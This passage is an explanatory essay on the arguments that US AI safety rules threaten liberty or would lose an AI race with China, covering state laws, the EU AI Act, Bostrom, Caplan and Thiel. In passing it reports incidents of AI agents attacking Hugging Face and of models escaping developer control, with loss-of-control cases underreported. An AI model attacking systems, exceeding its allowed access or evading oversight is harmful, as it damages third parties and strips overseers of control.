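# The arguments that AI safety rules threaten liberty or would lose a race with China

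## AI safety rules and the two objections to them

An AI safety rule is a legal duty meant to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, such as a biological weapon designed with a model's help or a system that escapes its developer's control. Some rules only make companies publish their safety plans, while others would ban a whole class of systems. In the United States, where companies do most of the world's work on the most advanced models, critics raise the same two objections to nearly all of these rules, that they threaten liberty and that they would make the country lose an AI race with China.

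The liberty objection is that AI safety rules lead to tyranny, through surveillance, control of speech or a world government. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, for example, President Donald Trump dismissed calls to regulate AI as a "globalist scheme" (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*). The race objection is that AI safety rules would let China overtake the United States in AI. Trump raised this objection earlier the same month, when he said that without winning AI, "we're going to be put in a very bad position" (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*).

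### What the rules apply to

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Lawmakers need a more precise test than "most capable", and they have mostly settled on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in operations (single steps of arithmetic) or chips. A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a law applies. California's threshold is 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

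Compute is a convenient measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and so knows whether the law will apply. But compute is only a proxy for danger. A better training method can produce an equally capable model with too few operations to reach the threshold. The California legislature seems to have expected this, since it requires a state department to recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definition.

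A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. When a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download, run and alter it on their own machines. No government can recall those copies, which is a problem for any rule that depends on withdrawing a dangerous model after its release.

### Five levels of strictness

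Safety rules differ so much in what they demand that it helps to sort them by strictness.

| Level | What it involves | Example | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Companies publish safety plans and report incidents; some laws protect whistleblowers | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act | SB 53 yes; RAISE from 1 January 2027 |
| 2. Testing with power to block | Models undergo tests or audits, and a government can stop a release | Dario Amodei's June 2026 proposal | Not in the US; the EU has part of it |
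| 3. Pacing | Developers slow gains in capability so that safety work can keep up | The September 2026 call by three heads of AI companies | No |
| 4. National ban | One country outlaws a class of AI | The Sanders-Casar bill | No |
| 5. International treaty | Several countries, China among them, agree to stop or limit development | PauseAI's proposed treaty | No |

**Disclosure.** Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's SB 53 as the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced models. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Its heaviest duties fall on companies that train models above the compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The company therefore sets much of its own standard, and the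 state can fine it for failing to follow its plan. The law defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

The same companies must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU, where similar disclosures go to regulators. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. Developers may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger. Only the state's attorney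 general can seek fines, which can reach $1 million per violation, and the law does not let California stop a release.

SB 53 covers fewer incidents than "incident reporting" may suggest. It treats loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for two and a half days, according to a lawsuit that California filed in November. The reported damage was to computer systems and data. A separate clause of SB 53 covers models that deceive their developers in ways that materially raise catastrophic risk, so the statute might still apply to some such cases. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the grounds for the suit as unfair competition and public nuisance, both much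 more general areas of law. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these cases.

New York's RAISE Act is close to a copy, with some sharper edges. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) lists the main differences:

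- Companies get 72 hours to report an incident where California allows 15 days.
- Large developers must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services and help pay for the law's administration.
- The department can write further regulations.
- Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.
- There are no whistleblower protections.

Illinois has gone a little further. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes a law signed in July that also starts on 1 January 2027 but adds mandatory third-party audits a year later. The law enforces the audits with fines, so it sits somewhere between levels 1 and 2.

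**Testing with power to block.** Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, a leading AI company. His June 2026 proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. If the risk proved unacceptable, the government could block the release. Amodei models the scheme on the Federal Aviation Administration but would also accept government-licensed private testers. He would limit the blocking power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism.

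Congress has not enacted such rules. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models.

The EU already has some of this power. Its AI Act came into force in 2024, and the European Commission's AI Office is among its enforcers (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026, *Global tug of war over AI rules*). The Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California figure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models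 itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*). A company needs no certificate before it releases a model in Europe. The Commission can intervene over a breach or a serious risk, whereas Amodei's scheme would make testing compulsory for every model above the threshold.

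**Pacing** means slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. In September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI asked the industry to slow down. Two days later Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The executives wanted something closer to a voluntary agreement than a law, though Phillips quotes Altman as saying that companies would need the government's help with "international coordination".

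A voluntary slowdown is not strictly a safety rule, since no law requires it, and existing law may even forbid it. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a lawsuit later that month accused the four companies of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. If the courts accept that claim, companies that want to slow down together will need Congress to permit it.

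**A national ban.** In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced on 3 September 2026 a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines this partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Congress has not passed it.

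The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the website of the campaign group PauseAI, which wants "an international pause, enforced by a treaty". China would have to sign, and the treaty would need a way to catch cheating. No such treaty exists, but the Sanders-Casar bill would direct the United States to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere.

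### Preemption, export controls and discrimination laws

The American rules now in force, or about to be, come from the states, which makes them vulnerable to preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) recounts that in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one, and several draft bills would. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a House draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic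 risks. The Senate draft would override state laws too. Preemption can replace state rules with a federal one that may be stricter, so it does not always mean fewer safety rules. After the November 2026 midterms, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive and thought a federal standard possible.

Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips or chip-making equipment abroad. They restrict hardware sellers but put no safety duty on the companies that train models. They matter to the race objection because chips determine how much compute China can use. One can want both strict export controls and strict safety rules, as Amodei does.

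Laws on algorithmic discrimination differ from safety rules, though people often group both as "AI regulation". The usual example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the law requires schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to check every year for discrimination, tell the people affected and let them appeal. A hospital choosing scheduling software might have to worry about such a law, but it would have no duties under California's SB 53, which applies to the few companies that train frontier models. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals, like Colorado's, deal with matters such as bias and discrimination, and that the RAISE Act is unusual in addressing catastrophic risk. A complaint about the burden of "state AI laws" may therefore be right about Colorado's law but have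 little bearing on SB 53.

### The same objections at every level

Critics raise both objections against all five levels. By the time California settled for disclosure, the federal debate had already stalled over what Brookings called "innovation, competitiveness, and government reach", which are milder names for much the same worries. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump denounced a "sick conspiracy" against AI and said that the United States must keep its lead over China, according to CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026). PauseAI's website includes an answer to the question of what happens with China if America pauses.

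The rules differ greatly in cost and reach. Astral Codex Ten, which favours safety rules, puts the cost of the disclosure laws at around 1% of the cost of training a model. A pause would stop the training of more capable models altogether. SB 53 requires some paperwork from a few very rich companies, whereas a treaty would require governments to check data centres in other countries, including hostile ones. An objection that is decisive against a treaty could therefore be weak against a disclosure law.

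Critics reply that each level leads to the next. Even Astral Codex Ten concedes that activists start with small requests and move on to larger ones, and Amodei's record fits that pattern. Anthropic backed the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. Then, in June 2026, he wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency to binding regulation, and that more aggressive measures might have to follow. He says the dangers had become clear in the meantime, above all when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much harm frontier models could do to cybersecurity. People who accept that explanation will see the rules as tightening in response to evidence, while those who don't will expect them to keep moving towards level 5 and will want to oppose them at level 1.

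## The case that safety rules lead to tyranny

People who expect safety rules to keep tightening tend to have a picture of where the process would end: a world authority that watches everyone and that nobody can remove. Nobody has to want this outcome for the argument to work. In its strongest form it has four steps:

1. Fear of a catastrophe makes people consent to powers that they would otherwise refuse.
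2. Prevention works only if no country or laboratory is exempt, since a single holdout could cause the catastrophe.
3. Leaving nobody exempt takes a power that can watch and coerce everyone.
4. Such a power would be permanent, because no rival would remain to challenge it.

If all four steps hold, trying to prevent one catastrophe causes another. The second could be worse, because survivors can rebuild after most disasters but can't escape a permanent tyranny. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case for steps 2 and 3, although the investor Peter Thiel, the argument's best-known champion, counts him as an enemy.

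### Why prevention might mean watching everyone

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and it can't put a ball back.

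Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom supposes that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Governments couldn't have kept the secret for long or collected all the glass. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which is enough people to destroy a great many cities. In the version he calls optimistic, civilisation survives through police raids on private homes, paid informants and execution on the spot for owning the wrong materials.

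The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is simply how the world works now, and he defines it by three features:

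- States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

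Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

He then looks for milder remedies and finds none that works in general. Speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones can buy time, but it doesn't solve the problem if attack stays easier than defence. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because for some weapons a single person would be enough. Controlling materials doesn't help when they are easy to get everywhere. That leaves policing good enough to stop almost any individual, together with global governance strong enough to compel any state.

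To show what the policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", fitted with cameras and microphones, around their neck. AI analyses the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP.

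Bostrom argues just as bluntly against exemptions, and critics of safety rules can cite his argument as a very clear statement of step 2. If one malicious use of a biological technology could kill billions, he argues, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it is well run and its constitution protects privacy.

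How far this argument applies to AI depends on who could cause the disaster. The Panopticon is meant for technologies that any individual could use to kill millions. Bostrom classes a race to build superintelligent AI as a different problem, in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to behave dangerously. A leading developer may have to launch a system before it is safe or lose its lead to someone more reckless. He is unsure that watching citizens would help at all with such problems, and thinks that states mainly need a way to make binding agreements with one another. Training a frontier model also takes a great deal of compute, so it is more like enriching uranium than wiring a battery to a piece of glass. An open-weight model that could help anyone make a biological weapon would be much closer to the second case.

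Bostrom declines to say whether the surveillance and the global governance would be worth having overall. He accepts that they could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a bad enough ideology captured a world government it could be "game over for political progress". A black ball might also give only hours or days of warning, so a state would have to build the monitoring system beforehand and keep it on standby. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way, though he thinks the risk might be worth taking. *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, a sceptical reply in The Daily Economy, stresses that 999 out of 1,000 of the people doing risky research in its own scenario are doing good things.

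Bostrom would begin with much smaller steps, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, therefore objected to its description of his plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". The objection is partly fair, but the critics' reading also has a basis in Bostrom's paper, where he concludes that fundamental changes in policing and global governance may be the only general protection.

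### Why a world tyranny might never end

The argument that tyranny could be permanent comes from the economist Bryan Caplan. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, treats a lasting world tyranny as a catastrophe in its own right, alongside nuclear war and pandemics.

The totalitarian states of the twentieth century didn't last very long, and Caplan asks whether that was luck. Earlier, on Econlib (2005), he argued that a totalitarian regime survives its founders only if the next generation of leaders still believes in it. While free countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind its rivals, but contact with freer and richer places demoralises those leaders. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no rivals to keep up with, and its future leaders would see no better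 example. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is "movement in the direction of world government" and the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. Supporters of safety rules may point out that this could include AI itself.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this is guesswork. The figure is high for something so terrible, but spread evenly over the first thousand years, it is about one chance in 20,000 per year. He also worried that "overblown doomsday worries" would become the excuse for a world government. That concern depends heavily on the worries being overblown, and of the other dangers in the volume, only nuclear war gave him pause. Someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone in the next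 few decades could accept all of Caplan's reasoning about succession and still prefer the treaty.

A world government might be dangerous even without a tyrant. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, which takes a libertarian position in favour of free trade and globalisation, points out that people can now "vote with their feet" by leaving a badly governed country. Under a world government they would have nowhere to go. It would also end competition between governments, one of the few checks that still works when voters pay little attention.

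*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview for people choosing careers that might reduce such risks, takes the danger seriously but ranks it somewhat below the most urgent ones, because it would require several unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks world tyranny is imminent, but a weaker one to the liberty objection, which holds that a treaty with real powers of enforcement would complete one of the hardest steps in advance for whoever later took control of it.

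### How fear could create consent

Thiel focuses on the first part of the argument, which is about fear. He co-founded PayPal and Palantir, a company that sells surveillance and data-analysis software to governments. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the false saviour who in Christian tradition rules the world shortly before its end. The libertarian magazine Reason obtained recordings and describes them in *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*.

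Thiel accepts that modern technology could bring about Armageddon, but he worries about what people will accept to avoid it. In a New York Times interview quoted by his friend and business partner Joe Lonsdale, he said that the default political answer to every existential risk is "one-world governance". In his view, someone who wanted to rule the world would therefore "talk about Armageddon nonstop" and offer to prevent it. This ruler's slogan would be "peace and safety", a phrase Thiel takes from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. He thinks people in earlier centuries might have pictured the Antichrist as a mad scientist, but in this century the Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science".

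Thiel therefore believes that people who campaign for worldwide control of dangerous technology are making it easier for a tyrant to take power. In the second lecture he named three "legionnaires of the Antichrist": Bostrom, the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for many years that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Thiel said such people "argue for world government to stop science". This is a poor description of Bostrom, who takes no overall position on world government and considers it because it could make it safe for science to continue.

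Thiel also thinks that part of the machinery for a one-world state already exists. He points to tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, which together have made it "quite difficult to hide one's money". Unlike Trump's complaint about a "globalist scheme", Thiel's warning extends to the United States. He sees the country as the natural candidate for the *katechon*, the force that holds the Antichrist back, but also as the most likely starting point for such a state.

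This argument rests on a belief about progress. Alexander Stern, a critic from the left, wrote in Commonweal in September 2025 that Thiel sees a society close to technological stagnation, with AI among its last chances of escape. On that view, slowing AI would do great harm. But Thiel also doesn't expect AI to be very powerful, and has compared its likely importance to that of the internet in the late 1990s. If he is right, the catastrophe the rules are meant to prevent isn't very likely, and the case against them is much easier to make. People who expect AI to surpass humans at nearly everything must weigh the same risk of tyranny against a much larger danger.

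Thiel has also published two essays with Sam Wolfe in First Things, a conservative religious magazine. The earlier one, *Voyages to the End of the World*, traces the Antichrist through four works of fiction. Its political argument is clearest in the discussion of *Watchmen*, a 1980s comic in which a billionaire fakes an alien attack on New York, killing millions, to unite the Americans and the Soviets under a world government. Thiel and Wolfe draw the lesson that "the way to secure power is to scare us about the future". They connect this with *One World or None?*, a 1946 film that demanded worldwide control of atomic energy, and restate its title as a choice between Antichrist and Armageddon, to which they answer "Neither".

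Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026, and the second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, followed on 15 July, according to Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*. In it, Thiel and Wolfe argue that Pope Benedict XVI privately believed he was living in the end times. They suggest that Benedict's candidate for the Antichrist was Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who hoped a shared ethic of all religions would bring world peace. The essay contains very little criticism of technology or climate regulators, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, presents it as an attack on them. Neither essay discusses AI regulation, and the second mentions AI only once, in a list of things that young people fear, so Thiel's case against AI rules comes from the lectures and interviews.

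### The argument without the theology

An atheist could accept most of what Thiel says, since frightened people do hand over power and ambitious people do exploit their fear. Bostrom himself expects that after terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A law review article, *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Lerner, 2017), had already given the argument a biblical setting, using the story of Babel to question global governance as an answer to existential threats.

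The theology does, however, affect which ways out are available. Thiel and Wolfe concede that philosophy has only one answer to the question "One world or none?", which is to choose the world state and live. The Christian can refuse both options because he "prays for new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities". Readers who don't share that faith need a different third option. The obvious candidate is limited rules that reduce the danger without a world state, but distrust of such rules is part of the liberty objection.

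The history in the first essay also fits poorly with the claim that fear creates consent. People in the 1940s had excellent reasons to be afraid. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the scientific work on the atomic bomb, publicly agreed that there could be no permanent peace without world government, and a book arguing for one became a huge bestseller, but no world government followed. Bostrom notes that several decades of nuclear fear brought only limited disarmament. He takes this as a sign that the world is bad at protecting itself, but it is equally a sign that countries don't give up their sovereignty easily, even when the threat is real and obvious. He also partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons, so partial control apparently achieved something even with some countries outside it.

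### The ratchet and "Orwellian AI"

Most libertarian critics of AI rules worry less about a world state than about what their own government will do. They often rely on the idea of a ratchet, the tendency of powers granted in an emergency to outlast it. The best-known version comes from the economist Robert Higgs, who argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew in each great crisis of the twentieth century, especially the two world wars and the Depression, and shrank only part of the way back afterwards. Thiel didn't cite Higgs in the lectures, but *Reason* interprets them as making the same argument. One of Thiel's examples is the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001.

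The ratchet is a more modest claim than Caplan's, so it is easier to defend. It requires only an agency that keeps its powers and seeks more, not a world government or a thousand-year tyranny. It also applies to rules that might actually pass. In August 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former AI and cryptocurrency adviser, attacked plans for an industry body that would set safety standards as a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). FINRA is the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Sacks expects the standards to start out voluntary, become mandatory and end up disadvantaging open models. Amodei's own move towards stricter rules shows that this forecast is plausible.

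The other domestic worry is control of speech. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that restrictions on social media began with material that nearly everyone condemned and kept widening as officials and campaigners asked for more. He expected the same to happen with AI, where the stakes would be higher because people will use it to deal with almost everything else. Whoever decides what AI models may output would then have enormous influence over what people think. Later that year, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names of what he described as a long campaign against technology, and traced many of the ideas behind it to communism.

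Sacks took up the theme while still in office, on the podcast of Andreessen's firm (dated 3 November in a16z's *David Sacks* (2025)). He thought "woke AI" too weak a name for the problem and preferred "Orwellian AI", meaning "AI that lies to you, that distorts an answer, that rewrites history" to suit a political agenda. The Western Journal's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* reports that he considered this the real danger of AI, rather than a *Terminator*-style machine uprising.

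Andreessen and Sacks are right to worry about a government that could edit the answers of a system used by a billion people, because no censor has had that power before. But the laws that come closest to granting it are those that regulate what a model says or how it treats different groups of people, such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. California's safety law, SB 53, doesn't regulate how a model describes a war or an election.

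The worry is more serious when a government can block a release. Officials who can hold up a product worth billions can ask for favours in return for approving it, such as more flattering answers about the president. Asking whether Amodei's scheme leads to the Antichrist is much less useful than asking whether its safeguards against favouritism would hold.

### Is a disclosure law a step towards a world state?

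The four-step argument is much stronger against some rules than others. It applies to a treaty that stopped the training of more capable models. Such a treaty would have to cover every country with enough chips, since one cheat could defeat its purpose, and somebody would have to check that countries complied. How intrusive those checks would need to be is a separate and partly technical question. The argument doesn't apply to a disclosure law. California learns about accidents at Californian companies whether or not France or China has a similar law, so the law works even if other countries are exempt, and it doesn't require a power over everyone. Bostrom draws a similar line. He says his hypothesis supports only the capacity to stop things that a very large majority strongly condemns and to settle disputes that could end in devastation. It gives no reason for a government to have more power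 over other matters.

A critic who argues that SB 53 will lead to a world state has to predict that each rule will bring a stricter one. That prediction about American politics may be true, but Thiel's reading of scripture is not evidence for it.

Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's version closes the debate. If the people who want to regulate AI are legionnaires of the Antichrist, nobody can discuss a particular regulation with them in good faith, even though Thiel sees them as naive rather than wicked. The description also counts against anyone who tries to answer it, because Thiel's tyrant and an honest person who feared a catastrophe would both talk about it constantly and ask for international cooperation. Thiel's test can't distinguish them because the difference is whether the danger is real. According to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist 'Wants a Nobel Peace Prize'*, Yudkowsky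 replied in religious terms, telling the Washington Post that, as he understood it, authorities from several Christian denominations had found Thiel's view of AI regulation incompatible with conventional Christian belief.

Some critics also object to who is making the argument. Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks a lot like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Stern charges more broadly in Commonweal that an industry that grew rich by watching its users is now posing as a victim of the state. Thiel partly admits the problem, saying in the lectures that companies like PayPal and Palantir "get partially co-opted". Stern is himself critical of safety rules, because he thinks talk of "safety" feeds the industry's story that AI is inevitable and that only a few people can control it. He would rather have rules that let the public decide what AI is for.

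None of this refutes the argument, which Caplan, who did not sell surveillance software, was making years earlier. But to be consistent, someone who fears creating tools a future tyranny could use should presumably worry more about software that helps governments track people than about a law that makes a few AI companies publish their safety plans.

Thiel's defenders mostly say that his critics take him too literally. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale compares the Antichrist to a player's first rough model of a complicated game, which is wrong in many ways but better than no model. People can find the model useful without believing in a literal Antichrist. It draws attention to a real possibility, that whatever protects people from AI or war could itself become what they should have feared. Lonsdale co-founded Palantir with Thiel and so has the same commercial interests,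 but his reading answers part of the charge about closed debate, since people can argue over a model and improve it. His reading is harder to reconcile with Thiel's naming of people as legionnaires of the Antichrist.

Reason defends Thiel's lectures as "surprisingly libertarian", citing his fear of a single world state and his dislike of financial surveillance. Thiel also opposes any fusion of church and state, and he refused to give his audience a formula for resisting the Antichrist, telling them to think for themselves. But the magazine also noticed less libertarian passages, in which Thiel praised the Cold War CIA as a rogue body outside the State Department and looked back fondly on an anti-communism in which "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse". When the danger is AI, Thiel warns against this same bargain, in which fear of something worse excuses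 extraordinary powers.

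## The case that safety rules would lose the race with China

People who make the race objection are also afraid of tyranny, but the tyrant they have in mind is the Chinese Communist Party. They don't need to predict that one rule will lead to a stricter one, because a single rule could do the damage just by slowing American companies down. The full argument has five premises, though hardly anyone states them all at once:

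1. The country that leads in AI will have the most economic and military power.
2. America's lead is small.
3. Safety rules slow American developers.
4. China would not slow down too.
5. A Chinese lead would be worse than the harm the rules prevent.

Anyone who rejects one of these premises can resist the conclusion. For example, a lead of many years would allow a long delay, and an equal delay in China would keep the lead unchanged. Most of the premises are also matters of degree, so a person could accept all five and still favour a rule that slowed companies very little.

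### Who relies on which premise

The Trump administration built its AI policy on premises 1 and 3. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), whose full title begins "Winning the Race", opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and compares the contest to the space race. David Sacks, who signed the plan, said the United States "must win the AI race" to remain the leading power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan's first recommendations are to remove red tape, on the grounds that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

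The plan's introduction gives no estimate of the lead and doesn't discuss whether China might slow down too. The plan allows for more rules than its title suggests. The officials wrote that the federal government should not interfere with states' "prudent laws", and they recommended research on controlling AI and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. A disclosure law could be compatible with these positions.

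Many Democrats accept premise 1. Senator Chuck Schumer warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would "fall behind everywhere" (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Senator Chris Coons said much the same about prosperity and safety (Elgan, 2026, *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*). The parties differ more on premise 3. The Republican senator Ted Cruz wants to out-innovate China and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) finds that Democrats are more inclined to think well-designed guardrails can help American companies lead.

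Vice President JD Vance relies mainly on premises 4 and 5. He worried that if America paused AI development to work on safety, people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. This worry makes sense only if China would keep developing AI during the pause. Amodei used the same two premises in 2023, when he told the Senate that an American pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values", as Abiri recounts. Both men were discussing a pause by one country, so their statements have little bearing on a disclosure law or a treaty that China had signed.

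Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes the strongest claims for premises 1 and 5. In September 2026 he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He also supplies premise 2. In April he put the American lead at just three to six months, according to the Miami Herald. If nothing else matters once China is ahead, as he also said in September, then no safety benefit could justify even a small risk of losing. But he probably doesn't mean this literally. In November he described plans for talks with China on testing advanced models before release, and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had agreed to the incident alert system in September, but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the lead. The administration seems willing to cooperate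 with China on safety as long as this doesn't slow American AI development.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applies premises 1 and 5 to the military. In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, told its leaders that "speed wins" and that they should treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers or users intend. The memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements that aren't in statute. It covers the department's own use of AI and doesn't limit laws for companies. Still, governments rarely say so openly that they prefer a less reliable system now to a more reliable one later.

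People in Silicon Valley held premise 5 before the present administration took office. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Andreessen, in an essay opposing safety regulation, calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". It also describes a full-page newspaper advertisement reading "America Must Win the AI War", which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, addressed to Trump the day after his inauguration.

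The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which one team made a more careful version of this argument. The team argued that falling behind in technology is the most dangerous risk and that moving first is the best deterrent. It concluded that the country can't wait for legislators to work out proper rules, and that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. On this view, even good rules could come at the wrong time, and whoever wins can write better ones afterwards. Abiri sums up this reasoning as "win first, tidy up later" and rejects it.

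Premise 5 is harder to assess than these statements suggest. Chinese dominance could be far worse than a large cyberattack, but a rule that made dominance very slightly more likely and an attack much less likely might still be worth having. The comparison also changes if the danger is that people lose control of AI altogether, because an American company could also cause that disaster, and winning the race would then not protect anyone.

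### Wanting both the lead and the rules

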